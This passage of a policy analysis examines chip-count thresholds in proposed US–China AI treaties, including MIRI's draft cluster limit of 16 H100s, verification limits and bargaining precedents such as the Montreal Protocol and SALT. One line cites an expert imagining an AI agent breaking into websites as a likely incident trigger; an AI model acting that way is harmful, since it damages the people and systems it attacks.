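A high threshold would exempt China's best chips only temporarily. If the Ascend 960 arrives on schedule and meets its target, a threshold of 14,000 would start covering Huawei's new chips in early 2027, probably before any treaty could enter into force. A threshold of 30,000 would not cover them until about the end of 2028, when the Ascend 970 is due. Chips already in use would stay exempt, but Beijing would have to keep asking for a higher threshold or accept that its best chips were covered.

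China also holds many American chips, and a threshold of 14,000 would cover its H100s and H200s, some of which were smuggled in. Beijing would have to declare chips that it has no official record of importing, or leave them out and risk being caught. A threshold above 15,840 would exempt the H100 and H200, but not the smuggled Blackwells.

A less obvious danger for China is that American companies could also design chips to fit under a high threshold. Nvidia has plenty of experience redesigning chips for the Chinese market, and it has access to better factories than Huawei. The B300's performance density is about 32, counting two logic dies of the largest printable size. At that density, Nvidia could build a chip with a TPP of 13,900 on about 440 square millimetres of silicon, while Huawei's 910C uses about 1,330 for less performance. Nvidia could make far more exempt chips than Huawei.

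How much a high threshold worries Beijing would depend on what the treaty did with covered chips. If states only had to declare them, China could accept many undeclared American chips in return for not having to declare its Ascends. If the treaty instead set an equal cap on both countries, a high threshold would let Nvidia keep expanding American computing power outside the cap. With a low threshold, the United States would reach its limit while China still had years of room to grow, since China's AI computing power in 2025 was 14% of America's, according to the brokerage Bernstein, quoted by 聯合新聞網.

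So the prediction holds for a treaty about declarations and inspections, but may reverse for one that sets equal limits. Under equal limits, Washington would resist a low threshold for the same reason that Beijing would want it. If Beijing proposed a high threshold for declarations and inspections, Washington could easily reply that Chinese diplomats have complained for years about rules written to catch one country, and that this threshold would cover only American designs among chips now on sale.

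## Proposed AI agreements that contain a chip threshold

The United States and China argue over export thresholds, but neither has published a treaty threshold that would bind its own data centres. Researchers have, and the most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Its researchers fear that such a system would wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by Washington and Beijing. The researchers call their figures best guesses.

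### A limit on clusters

The draft's threshold covers any set of AI chips whose combined speed or memory exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if links of more than 25 gigabits a second connect their machines, or if they work on a task together.

Speed is measured in H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues rate one H100 at 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. The limit for a cluster is 16 H100-equivalents, or a TPP of 253,184. Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,824 converts it to H100-equivalents, so Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's B300 as 3.4.

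| Chip | TPP | Fewest chips that exceed a total TPP of 253,184 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 16 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 22 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 8,752 | 29 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming card) | about 5,300 | 48 |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 51 |

The limit applies to total computing power, so it also covers large numbers of weak chips that a threshold for single chips would miss. One of the draft's examples of a covered cluster is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs with 18 times the computing power the limit allows. The draft also has no exemption for gaming cards, since its definition of AI chips can include hardware that owners could repurpose for AI. An internet café with 48 RTX 4090s might have to declare them.

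The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, 16 times the H100's 80. Scher and colleagues added it to stop developers from training a large model across many small undeclared clusters. It restricts China's present chips more than the speed limit does. Based on the memory usually listed for each chip (128 gigabytes for the 910C, 141 for the H200 and 288 for the B300), an owner could keep ten 910Cs, nine H200s or four B300s outside the treaty. The ten Huawei chips would have a little over half the combined TPP of the four B300s.

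The *If Anyone Builds It* website, which accompanies a related book, has a slightly different version of the draft. Its *Article II* has no memory limit and puts the H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, which moves the TPP limit to 253,440. Sixteen H200s have exactly that combined TPP, so they would exceed the other version's limit but not this one. The difference would affect few owners, but governments that wanted a dispute could start one over the rounding.

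### How the researchers arrived at 16

The cluster limit of 16 H100s follows from the draft's limits on training. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². They assume that training uses 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit, and reaches half of the chip's peak speed. Sixteen chips would then do about 16,000 trillion operations a second, reaching 10²² in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. If the limit were 64 H100s, an owner could reach 10²⁴ on undeclared chips in six months and continue into a banned run.

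The other consideration was the effect on ordinary users. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the threshold of 16 H100s and gives the same reason, adding that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

Inspectors would struggle to find clusters this small. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the enforcement measures in eight proposed agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible as the limit falls. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, which is 625 times the draft's limit. They may miss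 smaller ones, so inspectors would depend on sales records, tax and police powers, and people willing to talk.

The limit would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has dropped by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 would need to fall to about 5 after one year, fewer than 2 after two years, and below a single H100 after three. Within a few years, the limit would reach home computers. They therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods, which is probably the most contentious part of the draft.

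### Duties, and who could change the limit

Each party would have 120 days to find its covered clusters and move them into declared facilities. It would keep a register of the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chip and wait for approval. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. Militaries and intelligence agencies could get less intrusive checks, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might see this as unfair.

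A technical body, run by a director-general, would propose changes to the limit. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would oversee the body, and either country could veto any change. If delay posed a security risk, the director-general could change the limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

This arrangement is closer to the supercomputer accord, which also depended on two governments, than to the Wassenaar Arrangement, where any of 42 members can veto a change. When the United States and Japan could not agree, the supercomputer limit stayed too low and ordinary machines needed licences. If the United States and China could not agree to lower the cluster limit as training methods improved, it would instead stay too high, and more dangerous training would fall below it.

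### Who would carry the larger burden

For the three invented states, the limit covers every chip in any data centre, so the share covered is 100% in all three. State B would still have to register and guard twice as many chips as A for each unit of computing power, because A's chips have about three times the combined computing power of B's.

American companies would have far more chips to declare than Chinese companies. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which it attributes 1.12 million to China. Another 3.36 million belong to smaller and unknown owners, some of which may be Chinese. American developers also do more of the large-scale training that the draft would ban, though the ban would also cover China's leading models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement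 "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" but argue that continued racing would be worse.

The draft would have mixed effects on China's chip industry. Sales of AI chips between parties would normally be approved, so Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best products, which American law now forbids. But sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both council members, and Washington could use its veto to keep ASML's machines out of China indefinitely. The draft would also restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them. This restriction would apply equally to Nvidia and Huawei, but it would leave Nvidia with a chip several times as powerful as Huawei's.

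Scher and colleagues treat machines more strictly because a factory outlasts the chips it makes, so a state could join, build up its industry and then leave. This worry is sensible, but a Chinese official could still ask why the treaty should preserve the American advantage, and their replies to likely objections do not address that question. The council could also limit the number of AI chips made each year, but the draft has no rule for dividing that total between Nvidia and Huawei. Beijing would probably care more about that division than about the number 16.

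Importing states would get a supply of chips that today depends on Washington's goodwill. Parties could normally buy AI chips, while states outside the agreement would normally be refused both the chips and the machines to make them. The council's members would pay the regular budget. In return, importing states would accept the same inspections as the two powers but would have no vote on the rules. State C's 50,000 chips are about 3,000 times the limit. The limit would also cover a university with three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. A French or Indian developer training a model with more than 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either could refuse.

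Poland objected to being in Washington's second tier, and this draft would initially put every state except two in a similar position. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to bargain for seats on the council. The council could also invite others to join its discussions, which is probably the most a country like Poland would get.

The draft's commentary also mentions a staged alternative, in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents (a total TPP of 1.58 billion) within ten days and those with more than 10,000 (158 million) in the following 30 days. Huawei's planned system of 8,192 Ascend 950s has a total TPP of about 65 million, below both thresholds. State C would declare nothing in the first stage, and nothing in the second if it had spread its chips over sites of 10,000 or fewer. The early duties would fall mainly on the United States, which has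 the largest data centres. The drawback, according to Scher and colleagues, is that a slower process gives states more time to hide chips.

### Plans that leave the number open

Most other proposals don't say which chips they would cover. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, would impose a worldwide moratorium based on the computing power used to develop an AI system. This limits what people do with chips without defining which chips count. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and seven a registry of chip locations, but only one would move chips into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their study to AI accelerators and don't say how high the threshold should be. They also set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, where the unequal burdens would show up.

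The AI Futures Project, which earlier published the scenario *AI 2027*, released its recommendations in July 2026 as Plan A. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate advanced AI, so that neither has to fear the other is cutting corners. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two states would track 98.5% of chips at audited sites. If that means 98.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, about 300,000 could go untracked.

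Unlike a TPP figure, a percentage does not become obsolete when a new chip comes out. But the parties would still have to decide which chips count toward the total. If they counted only chips above 14,000 TPP, China could reach 98.5% without declaring any Huawei chip now on sale.

Plan A also has a rule for extending controls to consumer hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer chips seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to cap it and let companies trade allowances, or require designs that cannot train AI. The essay also disputes the charge that the plan would need mass surveillance, arguing that even the Chinese government could not secretly enlist the 5% to 10% of the world's computers that it would need. The rule depends on production volume, not chip speed, so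 faster gaming cards alone would not bring new duties.

### Whether states would sign

One objection to these proposals is that the leading state would never agree. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not let it happen, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign. They think leaders would change their minds if they understood the risk, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. They also point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of warships.

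The naval treaty shows that leading states sometimes give up weapons they already have. It provides less evidence about whether they would give up a technology that earns their companies money. Whatever the threshold, much therefore depends on whether leaders come to share the researchers' estimate of the danger.

A lagging state may instead refuse because it expects to catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports McGuire's view that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can. This complicates any talks on cooperation. Beijing would find a freeze more attractive if it doubted it could close the gap or feared superintelligence more than coming second.

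States might also stay out of an agreement and race ahead while its members paused. MIRI replies that an agreement can work without worldwide membership if its members control advanced chips, factories and cloud services, because they can then detect and deter projects elsewhere. For a small importing state, this is more a threat than an offer, because it would lose its chip supply if it refused to join. The threat would have little effect on China, which makes its own chips, so MIRI's argument depends on China being a member.

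### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but their public accounts mention no treaty threshold for chips. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

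The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at their Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

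Experts told VOA they expected a system for reporting incidents, not comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. This severity threshold is the only one the talks seem likely to focus on. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

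The next round was due in November. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. A state can share testing methods without revealing how many chips it has.

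Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account mentioned chips, although Washington's rule on remote access to chips took effect that day. The next day, Bessent said that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Veja reported that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled when the leaders met.

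The US government thus treats chips as a matter of trade and export policy, which it decides on its own. Trump told Fox News that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He had also put off tougher limits, saying he didn't want to insult China just before his trip there. Trump has little reason to fix the rules in a treaty when he uses chip sales as a favour or a penalty.

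Some researchers want to use the dialogue to prepare for one anyway. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that American officials use it to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that political support can depend on whether each side can check the other, so this preparation would be useful even if the two governments never adopt a cluster limit. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

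## Terms that could make one threshold acceptable to unequal states

Even if Washington and Beijing both wanted a treaty threshold for chips and preferred any of several figures to no treaty, they could still fail to sign one because each figure would suit one side better than the other. Political scientists have studied this kind of failure in arms control, trade and environmental talks. Negotiators have found terms that help avoid it, and most of these could be adapted to chips.

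### Deals that help everyone unequally

*How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle* (Farrell, 2024) describes a game in which two players gain only if they make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. States A and B from the earlier example would be in this position if both wanted a treaty, but A wanted a threshold of 4,800 and B wanted 14,000. Farrell recalls that the political scientist Jack Knight used such games to argue that power does more to determine which rule emerges than most economists think.

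Stephen Krasner made a similar argument about states in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He studied broadcasting, telecommunications, the radio spectrum and remote sensing (observing the earth from space), and found that governments mostly disagreed over which point on the "Pareto frontier" to choose. The frontier is the set of deals that nobody can improve for one party without making another worse off. Many scholars of the time thought instead that fear of cheating was the main obstacle to cooperation. Governments agreed on common rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the matter alone, but not for broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles.

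The United States can set an export threshold without asking China. A treaty threshold would need both governments to cooperate, as sharing the radio spectrum does, because neither can count the chips in the other's data centres without permission. If Krasner is right, the threshold they agreed on would reflect their relative power, and the state with the worse terms would try to renegotiate as its chip industry improved.

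Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, replies that Krasner poses a false choice, because governments nearly always have to agree on a deal first and then enforce it. How they expect enforcement to go affects how they bargain.

### Holding out for a better deal

Fearon's model has two states and two possible deals, x and y. A deal z is worth z a year to one state and 1 − z to the other, so one gains what the other loses. Until they agree, they pay yearly costs of c₁ and c₂, such as the expense of an arms race. They also discount future gains at a yearly rate r, which is low for patient governments. If they don't settle at once, the expected delay is:

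delay = (x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

With x = 1, y = 0 and costs of 5 each, the delay averages one year at a discount rate of 10% and five years at 2%. Patient governments hold out longer because they would benefit from the better deal for many years and lose little by waiting. The state that loses less from having no agreement tends to hold out longer and get the deal it prefers.

Patience also makes a deal easier to enforce, so it works in both directions. In Fearon's model, each state keeps to the deal if

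r × detection lag ≤ ln[(a + c) ÷ (a − z)]

where a is the yearly gain from cheating, c is the state's yearly cost if cooperation collapses, z is what the deal is worth to it, and the detection lag is the time a violation goes unnoticed. Take a = 2, c = 1 and r = 10%. A state that gets half the benefits (z = 0.5) would comply even if inspectors needed up to 6.9 years to catch it. A state that gets a tenth (z = 0.1) would comply only if they needed no more than 4.6. The units are invented, but the comparison matters for chips, because a treaty that treats one side badly needs faster inspectors.

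Fearon draws his main evidence from the Cold War. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. By the time of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), satellites could monitor missile sites, and the two sides argued mainly about antimissile systems, relative numbers and which missiles to count. Negotiators of a chip threshold would also argue about what to count.

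Washington and Beijing may each have a reason to wait, as Dulles did. Epoch AI expects the gap between the best American and Chinese chips to widen by 2027, while McGuire thinks China believes it can catch up in AI. The two governments can't both be in a stronger bargaining position later, but if each expects to be, both will put off the talks.

Drezner (2000) tested the theory on multilateral economic sanctions and concluded that enforcement difficulties, not bargaining problems, undermined them. Companies broke the sanctions for profit, and governments gradually abandoned them. Chip smuggling is a similar problem, so a treaty could still fail after states agreed to it.

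Fearon points out that states can usually choose among more than two deals and may split the difference. In models where each side knows what the other wants, the two sides then agree immediately, although delay can return when they hide their true limits. Chip thresholds allow fewer compromises than one might expect, since moving the threshold from 6,000 to 9,000 in the three-state example concedes nothing. Negotiators need other terms, such as dates and quantities, to create intermediate deals.

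States could also agree to a threshold for a shorter period. Fearon's model predicts faster agreement when the gains will last only a few years, because holding out for better terms is then worth less. A deadline on the talks can also help if negotiators believe it will hold. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Two rounds later, in the Uruguay Round, they let such deadlines pass.

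### Why popular rules ask little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that states comply with most treaties mainly because most treaties ask little of them. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. High compliance with shallow treaties therefore doesn't show that deeper ones would work without enforcement.

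In their model of a trade agreement, the need for enforcement grows quickly as tariff cuts get deeper. Two states begin with tariffs of 100%. The threat of returning to high tariffs for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of abandoning the deal forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

A high chip threshold could be popular for the same reason. At a threshold of 14,000, the treaty would cover none of state B's chips, so B would sign at once and its perfect compliance would be meaningless.

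Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that in a large class of problems, a treaty can add members without requiring less of each if members can accept different limits. Members did so in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. The trade-off arises when every member must have the same limit. Suppose eleven states, ranked by how much pollution they want to allow, vote on one limit for all. The sixth state's preference wins. If only the five strictest states join, the third state's preference wins, and the limit is tighter.

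Gilligan's reply doesn't directly apply to a common chip threshold, which sets one limit for all states, but it suggests keeping the number the same and varying the duties attached to it. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) similarly argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that depth has several dimensions. For example, a chip treaty could cover many chips but require only a yearly count, or cover few but let inspectors into every building.

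Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same agreement wastes incentives on states that would have joined for less, while separate agreements multiply the negotiating required. Tailoring duties to two or three groups of states would be manageable, but Poland's reaction to the American tiers shows that governments will fight over which group they are in.

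### Later starts

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer and gave developing countries ten more years to comply. Under the original text of *Article 5*, published by the UN Environment Programme, a developing country qualified if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year, and it could not exceed that amount during the delay. A country of 100 million people could therefore use up to 30,000 tonnes a year. The parties agreed on tighter limits in London in 1990, but the amended text applied them to developing countries only after a scheduled review. After that review, these countries got a ten-year delay for the London limits too.

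A state given extra time to comply can use the delay to build up stocks, so a chip treaty would need a ceiling on how many chips the state could hold during that time. It would also need to calculate each state's baseline from a period before the talks began. For the pesticide methyl bromide, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* set developing countries' baseline at their average use from 1995 to 1998. The parties met in December 1995, so a country that used more in the next three years could earn a larger allowance.

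Researchers disagree about how much the protocol achieved. Downs and colleagues cite studies suggesting that it mostly wrote down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and note that most cuts came before ratification. If so, the delay is weaker evidence than its admirers think, because it excused developing countries from a fairly easy treaty.

### Chips already installed

Governments could exempt chips that owners installed before a certain date. The SALT I agreement of 1972 similarly froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers at the existing level but let the Soviet Union finish the ones it was building, while the United States had none under construction.

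Such a freeze rewards whoever builds fastest before the cut-off date, and it gives both sides a reason to improve whatever it doesn't cover. SALT I allowed more submarine-launched missiles and did little to stop either side from improving its weapons. SALT II, signed in 1979, cut launchers and bombers but allowed 40% more land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

With chips, the exemption would favour the leader. At a threshold of 6,000, it would exempt 900,000 of A's chips and 200,000 of B's, and A's exempt chips would have six times the total processing performance (TPP) of B's. Inspectors would also need the exempt chips' serial numbers to stop owners from passing off new chips as old, so owners would have to declare much of the information the exemption was meant to let them withhold.

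### A threshold that moves with the best chip

A treaty could set its threshold at a fixed share of the best chip on the market, so that states would not have to renegotiate it every year. The closest precedent is the 2019 arrangement on Japan's public purchases of supercomputers, which only raised the possibility of tying later increases to international rankings.

In the example, the threshold is 37.5% of the TPP of A's best chip, or 6,000. If A's companies then released a chip with a TPP of 54,000, like Nvidia's B300, the threshold would jump to 20,250. The treaty would no longer cover any chip the three states already owned, including A's. One company could cause this by launching an expensive chip that few customers bought, so the formula would have to count only chips sold in large numbers.

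B would like a relative threshold because its own chips would stay below it for as long as B lagged. But a chip doesn't become less useful for training because someone has made a better one, and the MIRI researchers want their limit to fall as training methods improve. A relative threshold suits an export rule meant to preserve a lead, but it is a poor way to track who can train a dangerous model.

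### Reviews and votes

Someone must be able to revise the threshold if it needs revising, and a veto could prevent that. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty from 1947, either party to a dispute could veto a panel's ruling. GATT members used authorised sanctions only once. Under the World Trade Organization, which took over in 1995, a ruling stands unless every member rejects it.

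A chip treaty could have a technical panel propose a threshold each year, and the proposal would take effect unless all the parties objected. Under the supercomputer accord, by contrast, Japan could hold the threshold at 1,500 Mtops by refusing to change it.

Reversing the default gives the panel a lot of power, and governments will fight over who sits on it. By 2019 the United States had blocked so many appointments to the WTO's appeals body that the body could no longer hear cases. A government that lost a dispute could then stall the ruling by appealing. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let outsiders lower a threshold that covers its own data centres. They might accept a panel that could move the threshold only a little, say 10% a year, if they kept their vetoes over larger changes.

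### Guaranteed supply

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections, and all parties promise to share civilian nuclear technology as fully as possible. The treaty does not specify how much they must share, though, and the main suppliers later formed a group to restrict what they sell.

When India bought a Cray supercomputer in 1987, it was promised that exports would keep pace with technology, but a sale to Bangalore still fell through four years later. An importing state that accepts a chip threshold faces the same danger on a larger scale, so it should ask for a specific number of chips, a delivery date and the right to suspend inspections if the chips do not arrive.

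Suppliers also worry that a buyer could resell the guaranteed chips or rent them to a company the supplier would refuse to supply. But a guarantee gives suppliers a means of enforcement. Gilligan distinguishes benefits that members can deny to outsiders from those they cannot. If a treaty makes AI safer, a state that refuses to join still gets much of that benefit, but members can refuse to sell it chips.

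A chip threshold, like the rule requiring separate ballast tanks on oil tankers, concerns equipment that inspectors can see and count. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and shipowners mostly ignored the limits. Governments then began to require separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. Port officials could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, according to a study that Downs and colleagues quote. Importing states that broke a chip threshold could lose their supply, but other governments could not detain a data centre in the United States or China as they can a ship in port.

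### Equipment and raw materials

Negotiators can also trade a concession on chips for one on something else. Presidents Trump and Xi did this in their truce of November 2025, after which China paused its ban on mineral exports. In a treaty, China might accept a threshold of 6,000 if Washington stopped pressing the Netherlands to block sales of lithography machines, or the United States might want a guaranteed supply of gallium in return.

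These goods are hard to exchange for inspections because one side can keep what it receives. A state could take delivery of a lithography machine that works for years and send the inspectors home the next day. A supplier could reduce this imbalance by releasing spare parts and servicing in stages as inspections proceeded. A quarrel over minerals could also end the inspections. China first paused its mineral controls for about a year, but in November 2026 it extended the pauses by only two months, which is too short a commitment to design an inspection system around.

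### Which states must join first

A state may refuse to accept obligations until its rival does. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 addresses this by requiring 44 named states to ratify it before it takes effect. It has never taken effect because some of them have not ratified it.

The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which Gilligan notes accounted for 82% of world consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals it covered. A chip treaty could take effect once the United States, China and enough other states to reach a set share of the world's accelerators had ratified it. If the treaty also required ratification by Malaysia, the Emirates or the Netherlands by name, each could hold out for concessions.

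### The three states over five years

Suppose A, B and C agree on a five-year treaty with a threshold of 6,000 TPP. B does not have to declare its 12,000-TPP chips until year 4, and A guarantees to sell C 25,000 chips a year. After the first year, A adds 300,000 chips a year at 16,000 TPP on top of what it sells C, B adds 100,000 at 12,000 TPP, and C receives its 25,000 at 16,000 TPP. Nobody scraps any chips. In the second-to-last column, B's delay covers at most 300,000 chips, a limit similar to the Montreal Protocol's limit on consumption.

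| Year | Share of A's chips covered | B, no delay | B, delay | B, delay for up to 300,000 chips | Share of C's chips covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 83% | 40% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 86% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 100% |
| 5 | 88% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

For three years, A gets nothing from B. By year 3, B holds 400,000 undeclared chips with as much total TPP as 300,000 of A's best. In year 4, B declares 500,000 chips, which it would never have to declare under a threshold of 14,000. A also gives up the freedom to cut off C. A could still block any change to the threshold if the treaty gives it a veto, and it could break its promise to C and dare C to respond.

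The ceiling mainly protects A against a rapid buildup by B. It has little effect if B builds at the assumed pace, but if B added 300,000 chips a year, it would have 800,000 by year 3 and would have to declare 500,000 of them a year early.

B keeps its best chips undeclared while its industry catches up, and gives up the higher threshold that would have exempted them for longer. Its yearly declarations would add up to 1.1 million chips over the five years instead of 2 million. B could also refuse to start in year 4, after collecting three years of A's figures. A could protect itself by reporting only totals at first and giving locations and serial numbers when B begins. A should expect B to ask for a permanent exemption for its 400,000 delayed chips, which would reduce B's share in year 5 from 50% to 17%.

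A five-year term also leaves B with only two years of duties, and renewal talks would begin just as those duties took effect. A would want a ten-year term. By Fearon's reasoning, a longer treaty would make both sides bargain harder over the threshold and the delay, so A might have to choose between a quick agreement that requires little of B and a slow one that requires more.

The guarantee leaves C's share at 100%, but C's stock grows from 50,000 chips to 150,000. In return, C accepts full declaration from the first day, when its much larger neighbour B declares nothing. C cannot stop the treaty if only A and B must ratify, but it can refuse to join. Once inside, it can suspend inspections if deliveries stop, provided it has secured that right. If C's ratification were also required, it could probably get more than 25,000 chips a year, since that is only a twelfth of what A adds for itself.

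A would be less generous if B's companies rented C's new chips, because the guarantee would then be supplying A's rival. A would want limits on C's foreign customers, and C would have to decide whether the guaranteed chips were worth more than the customers it had to turn away.
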